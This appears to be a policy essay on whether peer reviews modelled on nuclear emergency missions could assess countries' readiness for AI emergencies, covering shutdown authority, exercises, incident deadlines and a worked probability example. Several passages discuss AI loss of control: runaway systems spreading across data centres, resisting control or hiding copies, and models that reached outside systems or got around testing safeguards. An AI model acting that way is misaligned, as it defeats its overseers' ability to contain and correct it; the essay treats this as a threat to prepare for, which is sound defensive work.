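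A team that wants a classification first submits documents about its organisation, training and equipment, usually with help from an experienced mentor. It then takes part in an exercise lasting about 36 hours while classifiers from other countries' teams watch. It must mobilise, pass through a simulated border, set up a base, coordinate with the local authorities, and find and free victims from collapsed buildings. A team seeking the "heavy" classification must show that it can work at two separate sites at once. Classified teams must be tested again every five years.

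The classifiers work from a checklist and can refuse to classify a team if, for instance, it can't cut through reinforced concrete, props up a damaged wall unsafely, runs short of its own supplies or can't keep working through the night. The team must then fix the problem before it can be classified. Like EPREV reviewers, the classifiers are peers who may one day face the same examination, so they too have reason to be lenient. But it is harder to excuse a failure that everyone can see, such as a concrete slab the team didn't cut through.

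The test also has limits. A team prepares for many months and knows the exercise date, so the classifiers see it close to its best. They can't tell whether the team's government would send it quickly enough in a real disaster. Classification is also voluntary, so a team that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

This method works for rescue teams because a team is small and has a fairly well-defined job. A whole country's nuclear response would be much harder to test this way, since it includes ministers, hospitals and thousands of officials, few of whom could leave their work for 36 hours. The method better suits parts of the response, such as a radiation monitoring team, a laboratory or the office that receives warnings at night. The IAEA's 2011 conference similarly proposed that both review missions and exercises should appraise the specialist teams that states offer to send abroad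 in a nuclear emergency.

### What each change would cost

An obligation to host an EPREV would be feasible if it applied only to countries with nuclear power plants. There are about thirty of them, so one mission to each every ten years would mean about three a year, and the IAEA carried out eight in 2012. Covering all of its roughly 180 member states would take 18 a year, and finding enough reviewers could be difficult. Other services would also need reviewers. In 2013 Britain alone was supplying experts for about four IRRS missions a year, according to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013).

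The political difficulty is greater, because the countries whose participation would matter most are also the ones best able to block an obligation. Publishing the findings and attaching consequences to them might also make officials less willing to admit weaknesses to reviewers. This is less of a problem with a witnessed test, because observers can see whether the warning went out.

Short timed tests during voluntary missions therefore look like a better first step for judging readiness than another attempt at a treaty. They would not help with states that never invite a mission. For those states, the most that governments would accept at present is probably a published list of which states have hosted a mission and which have not.

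| Arrangement | Consent | Publication | Consequence of a bad result | Live test | Price in participation and candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPREV | Host must invite it | Full report, unless the host objects | None | Rarely | Most of the largest nuclear states stay away; officials can speak fairly freely |
| Swiss proposal of 2011 | Compulsory | Full report, without confidential details | IAEA tells other states if recommendations are not carried out | No | Too few states would accept it |
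| EU reviews | Compulsory for members | Topical reviews are largely open | Court action is possible, mainly for not holding a review | No | Covers one region; relies on national self-assessment |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Reporting is compulsory for parties | National report, unless the party objects | Criticism from other parties | No | 13 of 98 parties sent no report in 2026; states describe themselves |
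| ICAO audits | Compulsory for all members | At least a summary | Other states may restrict flights | No | Nearly universal; states have more reason to defend their record than to volunteer problems |
| ConvEx-3 | Voluntary | General lessons, no national scores | None | 36 hours | Wide participation because nobody can fail; mistakes are cheap to admit |
| Rescue team classification | Voluntary | List of classified teams | No classification | About 36 hours | Weak teams can stay away; depends less on candour because observers watch the work |

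## What a review of AI emergency readiness would need

An AI emergency could begin with criminals using a powerful model to attack hospitals and power grids, or with a model acting outside anyone's control (known as loss of control). A country is ready for one if it can detect the incident, decide on a response, restrict or shut down the systems involved, and keep essential services running throughout. Foreign experts could review that ability much as an EPREV team reviews nuclear arrangements, but they would lack most of what an EPREV team relies on.

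| What an EPREV relies on | Closest AI equivalent in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard for governments | Official guidance for companies, and researchers' frameworks | Requirements for governments that several countries accept |
| A national hazard assessment | International scientific reports and lists of warning signs | Each country's own account of what an AI incident could disrupt |
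| Named responsible bodies | Offices that receive incident reports | Clear authority over the whole response |
| A stock of reviewers | Model evaluators, cyber responders and emergency planners | People trained to review a government's arrangements |
| A trusted secretariat | Several international bodies | A mandate to run reviews |

The missing standard is the most serious of these gaps. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for responding to a loss of control, and that there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

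Researchers have started to fill the gap. Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the work into response (containing and neutralising the system) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, which might one day serve a similar purpose to the five nuclear preparedness categories. But no government has agreed to be judged against either framework.

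China and the EU have official texts, but these mainly set out what AI companies must do. A reviewer could use them to check whether a developer has an incident plan, but not whether the interior ministry has one. For nuclear emergencies, the IAEA has a matrix of nearly 40 pages that matches the requirements of GSR Part 7 with the organisations that typically carry them out. Producing an equivalent for AI would take a lot of work.

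Reviews could start before that work is finished. EPREV ran for 19 years without published guidelines. A provisional checklist of a few pages would probably be enough for the first AI reviews, and the reviewers would use their experience to improve the next version.

Finding reviewers looks easier than agreeing on a standard. Staff at national AI institutes can test models, but most have presumably never run an emergency operations centre, while civil protection officials know how to run one but not how to test models. An AI review team could include both groups, much as EPREV teams combine technical and emergency management specialists.

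### National plans and exercises

China has done the most to bring AI into its national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level and urges Australia to do the same.

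China's more useful document is a set of emergency response guidelines, because responders need more than a place on a list to know what to do in an emergency. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the guidelines in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think China's rules as a whole still focus more on harmful content and ordinary security problems than on catastrophes. They also recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis, so these are probably not yet routine there.

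The United States has held more exercises than it has written plans. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two tabletop exercises that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran with industry. In one, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. This is the closest American example of a government testing its own procedures, although the playbook is about cyber incidents and would cover only part of a wider emergency.

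Think tanks have simulated the more extreme cases. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another simulation, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Such games are good for finding questions nobody has thought about, but they don't show whether the real agencies could reach each other at night, because they don't use those agencies' systems.

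*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US federal government to prepare for sudden AI threats to national security, including loss of control. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, says there is still no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It notes that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but says that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

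In Europe, the best evidence comes from exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet whose government had publicly backed the developer of a model called FlowGPT. In the scenario, criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

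The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. An EPREV-style review could find all of these gaps through interviews and documents, probably in a few days.

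The exercises were only discussions. Nobody sent a real warning or switched anything off, and the officials knew they were in an exercise. Britain helped design them but was not one of the three countries that took part, so they are not evidence of how its government would respond.

AI companies are also planning for their worst cases, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October. A reviewer would want to know whether these plans fit the government's, since companies and government would need to be able to contact each other in an emergency.

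### Who could order a shutdown

The developer would usually be the first to act, because it controls the servers through which people reach its model. Google, for example, paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. Companies that rent out computing power could also cut off the hardware a runaway system needs. It is harder to say who could force a developer or computing provider to act if it refused or hesitated.

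The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine providers that don't comply. But the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the power seems better suited to an unsafe product than to an attack that spreads overnight.

British ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, though Parliament did not write it with AI in mind. American officials would also have to rely mostly on powers created for other purposes, such as export controls. These powers may work well in an AI emergency, but lawyers should check before one happens.

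In early 2026 many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of worries about data security. This shows that Beijing can act fast on organisations it controls. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing could stop a private company that wants to keep its model running, or restrict software that thousands of people have already downloaded.

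Most countries have no leading AI developer, so their governments could at best ask a foreign company or its government to shut down a model. They might block access to the model at home, but their most dependable option would be to disconnect it from their hospitals, banks and power grids. A reviewer in such a country should spend less time on shutdown orders and more on whether those services can work without AI.

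### What companies and governments have promised

Three pledges and appeals from autumn 2026 are relevant to AI emergencies. The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to covering emergency response. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* names only six states but notes that others could still join, which may explain the difference.

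Under the Paris Call, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. All the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems. They only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it comes to closer cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the text is too weak.

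That criticism seems fair, but an early warning system would at least need somebody in each government ready to receive a warning. The signatories did not promise to check that they have such a person, or to let anyone else check.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

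Guterres's appeal does not commit any government to act. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor would have to take it up. He was speaking at the end of a summit in Barbados, where participants called for stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, especially in poorer countries. They were calling for investment in states' own readiness, not for a review of it.

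In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models with internal controls, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check those controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. It does not provide for any review of the federal government's ability to respond if the controls failed.

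Companies have not always kept such promises. Eight of the 20 that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even if every company and government kept its word, none of these three texts provides for foreign experts to visit a ministry and examine its emergency plan.

### Who could run the reviews

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI safety and security institutes, has the most relevant technical staff. The Paris Call mentions the network's role in making tests of models comparable between countries. The network began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU but not China. Its institutes specialise in testing models, so it would need civil protection agencies as partners. Without them, reviewers might examine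 a country's models closely but hardly look at the country's emergency services.

The UN has the advantage of including all countries. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report the same day. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But the dialogue is a two-day meeting and the panel assesses science, so neither is set up to send teams into countries. They could help countries agree on a standard, and another body could run the missions.

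People have proposed an "IAEA for AI" since at least 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards as one reason for concern.

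These proposals are modelled on the IAEA's better-known role as an inspector. A peer review service needs much less than an inspectorate: a few permanent staff, a list of experts, a training course and governments willing to host a visit. It would also be quicker to set up. Three or four governments could agree to review one another next year, whereas the IAEA's Statute came into force in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953.

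A pilot of that kind, with the network supplying technical experts and each country's civil protection agency supplying emergency planners, looks like the most practical start. The network's members are mostly friendly with one another, so outsiders might not trust the results. If the method worked, a UN body could later offer it to all countries, including those without an AI institute.

### Five nuclear requirements in AI terms

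Five of the requirements in GSR Part 7 carry over fairly well to AI emergencies. The questions below are examples a reviewer could ask, and a host could produce or demonstrate most of the evidence during a short visit.

| Requirement in GSR Part 7 | Question for an AI review | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment (4) | Which essential services would fail if the AI models they use went offline tonight or began giving harmful instructions? | A dated list of services and the models they depend on, and results from disconnecting one of them |
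| Command (6) | Who decides at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that an incident is a national emergency, and who decides if that person can't be reached? | A written threshold, a signed delegation of powers and the log of an unannounced call |
| Notification (7) | How long does a developer's warning take to reach an official who can act on it, and then a hospital? | Time stamps from a test message sent along the whole chain |
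| Protective action (9) | Can the government get a dangerous system restricted, and can services continue without it? | The legal power, a draft order, and a timed trial in which a provider cuts off a test system |
| Exercises (25) | What went wrong in the last exercise, and what has changed since? | An evaluator's report, dated corrections and a repeat of one step that failed |

#### Hazard assessment

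A nuclear hazard assessment starts with facilities, but an AI assessment would have to start with the AI systems a country depends on, because a model running on another continent can fail in every country that uses it. Most governments are exposed to a hazard they don't regulate, much as Luxembourg is exposed to the French reactors at nearby Cattenom.

The assessment should also include warning signs to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the intelligence services' practice of "indications and warning" to loss of control. A reviewer could ask which indicators a government has chosen, who watches them and what that person does when one changes. A government that relies on the developer to alert it has no early warning of its own.

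#### Command

Reviewers should find out whether the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry is also responsible for restricting it, and whether anyone else can declare an emergency. Nuclear reviewers rarely have to ask this, but the European exercises suggest that it matters for AI. In the scenario, the government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A minister who promotes the industry may therefore be slow to restrict its most successful product.

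Even a rough threshold can be useful. For example, a government could decide that ministers will automatically meet within an hour if an AI-enabled attack disables two hospitals or one regional power grid. Officials could still argue about the response, but they would start discussing it an hour or two earlier.

#### Notification

In an emergency, a nuclear plant's operator has to notify the authorities promptly. The deadlines in AI rules, which Zhang and colleagues set out, are much longer:

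| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

If a model disabled part of a power grid at ten on Friday night, its developer could report this at ten on Sunday night and still meet the EU deadline. That may be soon enough for a regulator investigating the incident, but it is far too late for the people who have to keep hospitals running. Companies may well call much sooner in a real crisis, but meeting the legal deadline is very weak evidence of readiness. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a faster channel exists and test it.

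#### Protective action

Responders will often have to act before they understand the problem. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have, before deployment, a short-term containment plan for what to do with the system until the cause is found. A reviewer could pick one system, such as software that helps dispatch ambulances, and ask the person on duty for its plan.

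Shutting down a model can also do harm, just as evacuating a town can. If hospitals use the model to check prescriptions, a sudden shutdown might be more dangerous than leaving it running under supervision for a few hours. IAEA reviewers asked Canada to justify its protective actions, and reviewers of AI readiness could ask a government to compare a full shutdown with milder steps, such as cutting off the model's internet access or limiting it to a few trusted users.

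#### Exercises

Tabletop exercises are inexpensive and work well for questions about authority, such as who can order a shutdown. They should be only part of the programme, because they don't test whether anyone can carry out the decisions made. Detection and response can be tested more realistically for AI than for nuclear power. A plant operator can't release radiation to test the alarms, but a cloud provider can run a harmless program that behaves like a runaway AI system while observers time how long it takes to find and stop it.

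### Where the analogy fails

#### There is no fixed site

Nuclear planners can draw a circle around a reactor and decide who inside it should shelter or leave, but a large AI model may run in data centres in several countries and have users around the world. Reviewers of AI readiness could still visit a national contact point, a cloud provider and a hospital, but a data centre visit would tell them little about which services would fail without it. They would also need an up-to-date list of who depends on which systems, which is harder to compile than a map of a nuclear planning zone and goes out of date sooner.

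#### Private companies hold the information

Private companies run many nuclear plants too, but a regulator licenses each plant and can demand its emergency plan. Governments know much less about what happens inside AI laboratories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests. Outsiders know about these incidents largely because the companies chose to report them.

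A host government can invite reviewers into its own ministries, but it may have no right to bring them into a company, particularly a foreign one. Developers and cloud providers would therefore probably need to be parties to the terms of reference for an AI review. Otherwise the team would see only the government's side of any arrangement that involves them, and the companies' side might be more important.

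#### Weights can be copied

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal others. The closest nuclear comparison is a stolen radioactive source, but police can recover a source, and a thief can't quickly make many copies of it.

When the downloadable model appeared in the European exercises, officials lost the influence they had over FlowGPT's developer. A shutdown order has little effect in such a case. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Reviewers should therefore give a country little credit for shutdown powers alone. They should also check how well it protects its critical systems and how long its services can keep running on paper, by telephone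 or with older software.

#### The hazards change within months

A nuclear standard can last ten years, and an EPREV takes about a year from the preparatory meeting to the publication of the report. A report on AI readiness could be out of date by the time it is published, because a new model might have abilities that the reviewers had not considered.

Companies' safety policies can change just as fast. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A government that relied on that pause in its emergency plan would have had to rewrite the plan.

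An AI review would have to be shorter and more frequent than an EPREV, perhaps three or four days every year with a report within a month. It should concentrate on abilities that would be useful whatever the next model can do, such as reaching the right official at night, cutting off a system's access and running a hospital without it. The standard could have a short core that changes rarely and a list of hazards that experts revise every few months. Even then, a country that did well might have to be tested again before the next annual review.

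## Could voluntary review verify AI readiness between states?

A pilot among friendly governments could help them find their own weaknesses. Strict verification, as in safeguards inspections, is harder, but governments could have practical reasons to want it. If a runaway system is using data centres in two countries, shutting it down in one achieves little unless the other can do the same. Gruetzemacher points out that responding across borders requires either coordinating with another country or violating its sovereignty.

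Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns rules for developing and using models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) also considers agreements to prepare for emergencies. Its example is detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems, which it rates as not verifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort, mainly because a state can't easily prove to others what its computers are doing.

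That rating is probably too pessimistic for readiness as a whole. Much of readiness depends on whether officials answer the phone, ministers have the right legal powers and hospitals can work with paper records. Foreign observers can check all of this without seeing any code.

### The case for yes

With a state's consent, reviewers can enter places that are hard to observe from outside. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the duty officer knows whom to call. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet.

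Some states have voluntarily opened quite sensitive places to foreign experts. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification mechanism, so some of its members have invited one another to review how they carry it out. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes six such reviews between 2013 and 2022. China, India and the United States sent experts to the first, in France. In 2016 Germany let foreign experts into a military microbiology institute in Munich. A government willing to do that might also let foreigners watch an emergency call-out.

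Repeated visits could also produce a shared standard, since reviewers who have seen several countries learn which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues find that China, the EU and the United States are independently adopting similar mechanisms, which reviewers could build on. These include risk assessments based on what a model can do, graduated responses and rapid incident reporting.

The most ambitious argument is that refusing a review would count as evidence against a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But that presumption makes sense because the state has already promised to cooperate, and a voluntary scheme involves no such promise.

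Election monitoring shows how refusal can still become informative. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) studied why governments invite foreign observers to their elections. According to a summary of her argument on the blog Election Updates, democratising governments first did so to show that they were sincere. As the benefits of being seen as a democracy grew, other genuine democrats followed, until people believed that all genuine democrats invited observers and took a failure to invite them as a sign that a government wasn't democratic.

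For AI, this would require well-prepared governments to be reviewed first and to gain something from it, such as earlier access to shared warnings. EPREV has not achieved this in more than 25 years, because hardly anyone takes a large nuclear state's absence as a sign that it is unprepared.

### The case against, and some replies

The most common objection to the biological reviews is that the host controls them. Espona reports that Cuba doubted the reviews' value because they are completely voluntary, and that Iran warned of "a false sense of assurance". Russia complained in a diplomatic note that one review created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". These governments may have had other reasons to dislike the reviews, but their objection is still a good one. Espona accepts that host control limits how much assurance a review can give other members.

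She suggests that states agree beforehand on templates for a review's focus, its procedure and the information the host must reveal. This wouldn't force any state to host a review, but a host could no longer design one around its strengths.

A host government can also choose its reviewers. Daxecker and Schneider argue in *Who Invites Whom* that governments at risk of being accused of election fraud try to offset critical observers by also inviting friendlier ones. The New Republic's *Egypt's Elections* describes a "shadow market" of pseudo-monitoring. If AI reviews became prestigious, someone would probably offer flattering ones. Having a secretariat draw reviewers by lot would help, but it couldn't stop a government from using a rival service.

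Secrecy is a harder problem, because the openness a state needs to prove that it is complying may make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has a similar aim, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. These tools would mostly check claims about models and computing, and a readiness review can largely avoid such claims. For example, reviewers don't need to see how a hospital's AI model works to find out whether the hospital can manage without it.

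Readiness also declines between visits. Espona describes a peer review as a "snapshot" and says it is often unclear whether a host later fixed the gaps. Because AI hazards change fast, each review result could have an expiry date.

Finally, a state may gain by looking ready when it isn't, since this could reassure its neighbours, attract AI companies or avoid demands for stricter rules. Hyde told students that the early hosts of election observers were almost all "true democrats", but that pretenders later had more reason to invite observers too (The Daily Universe, *Unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning*, 2012). The pretenders then moved to forms of manipulation that observers were less likely to see.

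An unready government could do much the same by drilling one impressive team and neglecting the others. Interviews are a weak defence against this. Baker and colleagues list them among six ways of verifying AI rules, but say their effectiveness depends on how well people can lie. A live test is harder to fake. If officials reach a minister within 20 minutes at a time someone else chose, they have shown that they can do it, whatever their motives.

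China has raised the concern that voluntary measures, such as the biological reviews, might get in the way of a binding agreement on verification. This seems less of a concern for AI, since no binding agreement on emergency readiness is close. States could even use early reviews to test methods for a later treaty.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much these arguments matter. All the figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

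Suppose 300 of 1,000 states are ready for an AI emergency. A ready state invites a review with probability 0.6 and an unready one with probability 0.2. If reviewed, a ready state passes with probability 0.9 and an unready one with probability 0.4.

| | Ready states | Unready states | Chance that such a state is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| Invite a review | 180 | 140 | 0.56 |
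| Invite one and pass | 162 | 56 | 0.74 |
| Invite one and fail | 18 | 84 | 0.18 |
| Don't invite one | 120 | 560 | 0.18 |

The invitation alone raises the estimated probability that a state is ready from 0.30 to 0.56, and passing the review raises it to 0.74. Voluntary review therefore provides real evidence in this example, but about a quarter of the states that pass are unready. That error rate could be acceptable to a donor deciding where to send help, but probably not to a neighbour deciding whether it can do without its own defences.

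The last two rows give the same result by coincidence, but the match points to a problem with incentives. If other governments judge a state that fails no more harshly than one that stays away, an unready state loses nothing by inviting reviewers and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. More unready states are then likely to invite them. If ready and unready states invite reviewers equally often, the invitation carries no information, and a state that passes the same ordinary review has only a 0.49 probability of being ready.

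#### Which design choices matter most

The calculation is easier to follow using odds, the ratio of ready states to unready ones, which start at 3 to 7. A ready state is 3 times as likely as an unready one to invite a review (0.6 ÷ 0.2) and 2.25 times as likely to pass it (0.9 ÷ 0.4). Multiplying the starting odds by both numbers gives about 2.9 to 1, which is the probability of 0.74 in the table.

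The number to watch is therefore the share of unready states that pass. Suppose the host narrows the scope to what it does well, so that unready states pass with probability 0.7. Or suppose an unannounced, witnessed test cuts that probability to 0.1:

| Type of review | Chance that an unready state passes | Readiness after a pass, if ready states invite three times as often | Readiness after a pass, if both kinds invite equally often |
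|---|---|---|---|
| Host narrows the scope | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary review | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Unannounced witnessed test | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

When the host narrows the scope, passing the review raises the probability that the state is ready only slightly above the 0.56 already implied by its invitation. Passing the witnessed test raises it much more, to 0.79 even when unready states invite reviewers as often as ready ones. This matters because the organisers can control the test's design but not which states volunteer.

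Making the ordinary review easier for ready states to pass achieves much less. If every ready state passed it, the chance that a state that passes is ready would be 0.76 instead of 0.74. Even if the witnessed test were somewhat unfair, so that ready states passed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, a state that passed would still have a 0.89 chance of being ready. But a state that failed would then have a 0.36 chance of being ready, so it should get a second attempt before anyone draws conclusions.

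A tough test might also halve the number of invitations from both ready and unready states. A state that passed would still have a 0.92 chance of being ready, but only 160 of the 1,000 states would invite a review, compared with 320 before. The chance that a state without a review is ready would rise from 0.18 to 0.25, close to the initial estimate of 0.30 for all states. Other governments would therefore know more about the few states that were reviewed, but less about the rest.

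If Hyde's pattern were repeated, refusing a review would be stronger evidence about a state's readiness than inviting one. Suppose 95 per cent of ready states and 80 per cent of unready ones invited reviews. A state that didn't invite one would have only a 0.10 chance of being ready, and a state that did would have just a 0.34 chance, judging by the invitation alone. Invitations become less informative as refusals become more so, which leaves the test to provide nearly all the evidence about states that invite reviews.

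The result also becomes less reliable with time. If a quarter of ready states lapsed each year and no unready state improved, a 0.92 probability of readiness from the witnessed test would fall to 0.69 after one year and 0.52 after two. A year-old result from the best test would be slightly weaker evidence of readiness than a fresh one from an ordinary review.

The example's simplifications mostly make the review look more reliable than it would be. It treats readiness as all or nothing, although a country might handle a cyberattack well and a runaway model badly. It also assumes that unready states that invite reviewers are no more likely to pass than other unready states, but the ones that invite reviewers may be the ones that have rehearsed. The result also depends on the share of states assumed to be ready at the start. If only one in ten were ready, a state that passed the witnessed test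 would have a 0.75 probability of being ready.

### Evidence that needs no invitation

The example groups together all states that decline review, which would be unfair to a well-prepared country that does not want foreign visitors. Public information can help distinguish the prepared states in this group from the unprepared ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for rating countries without visiting them. The criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether the country has held an exercise involving AI since 2024. Raters check official websites, exercise reports and incident databases.

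These criteria can show that an exercise took place, but not how well it went. A government that keeps its plans secret would also score lower than it should. The criteria are mainly useful for checking what hosts tell reviewers.

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors already combine sources in this way. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of their tools and found that the system works because inspectors compare what states declare with what they collect themselves and what they find in other sources. She considers a public database of news, company announcements and research papers one of the most feasible tools to copy for AI, since nobody needs a government's permission to build one. Reviewers could use it to check a host's claim that it had never had a serious incident.

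### A first mission

The pilot governments could sign identical terms for the first missions before anyone knows which of them will go first. The sketch below is deliberately small, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Part of the mission | Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One chain, from a developer's or cloud provider's alarm to the official who can order a restriction | Hosts choosing only their strengths |
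| Team | Seven people: three emergency planners, three AI or cloud engineers and a coordinator | Reviewers who understand only half the subject |
| Selection | The coordinator draws names by lot, and the host may reject one | Friendly reviewers |
| Visit | Three days of interviews and checks of records | Long missions that are out of date when they end |
| Test | One shutdown or fallback test at an hour the team leader picks | Rehearsed answers |
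| Publication | A summary within 30 days, which the host can't block | Hosts that take the credit and bury the findings |
| Return visit | One day within six months, plus one unannounced call | Readiness that decays |

At least one reviewer should come from a country that isn't an ally of the host. Otherwise the results would have little value to countries other than the host and its allies.

#### The test

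In a country with a large cloud provider, the test could be to shut down a harmless program that copies itself from one isolated machine to the next. The host and the provider would agree on a four-week window, and the team leader would choose when within it engineers started the program. Observers would note when the provider detected it, when the warning reached the government, when an official with the legal power gave an order, and when the last copy stopped.

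Two people in the host country would know about the test in advance, so that they could call it off if a real emergency began. The reviewers and the host would agree on the pass mark beforehand. For example, an authorised official might have to respond within 30 minutes, and the provider might have to stop the program within two hours. Without a fixed mark, the reviewers and the host would end up negotiating over whether three hours was good enough.

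A country without such a provider could test a fallback instead. An ambulance dispatch centre might switch off its AI software for four hours on a weekday, with extra staff present and a technician ready to restore it. Observers would compare response times with a normal shift's.

Gruetzemacher's framework suggests limiting a first test to mild measures. He separates circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures prepared in advance, from escalatory measures against a system that is actively resisting control. Governments can introduce circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, and the mildest include kill switches and isolated test environments. Shutting down parts of a national network is in a more severe class, and no government should have to do it just to show reviewers that it is prepared.

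This limits what a pass can show. A provider that stops a harmless program in 40 minutes might still fail against a system that hides its copies, though one that can't stop the harmless program would almost certainly fail against such a system.

#### Secrets and publication

The reviewers would need times, names of posts and legal powers. They wouldn't need model weights, source code or the location of backup sites, and the terms of the review should exclude these from the start. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), staff of the verification body would face criminal penalties for leaks. The pilot governments could likewise apply their existing secrecy laws to reviewers.

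The host could refuse to answer any question, but the published summary would list the subjects it had refused to discuss. This list would remove the doubt that an EPREV report leaves about subjects it doesn't mention.

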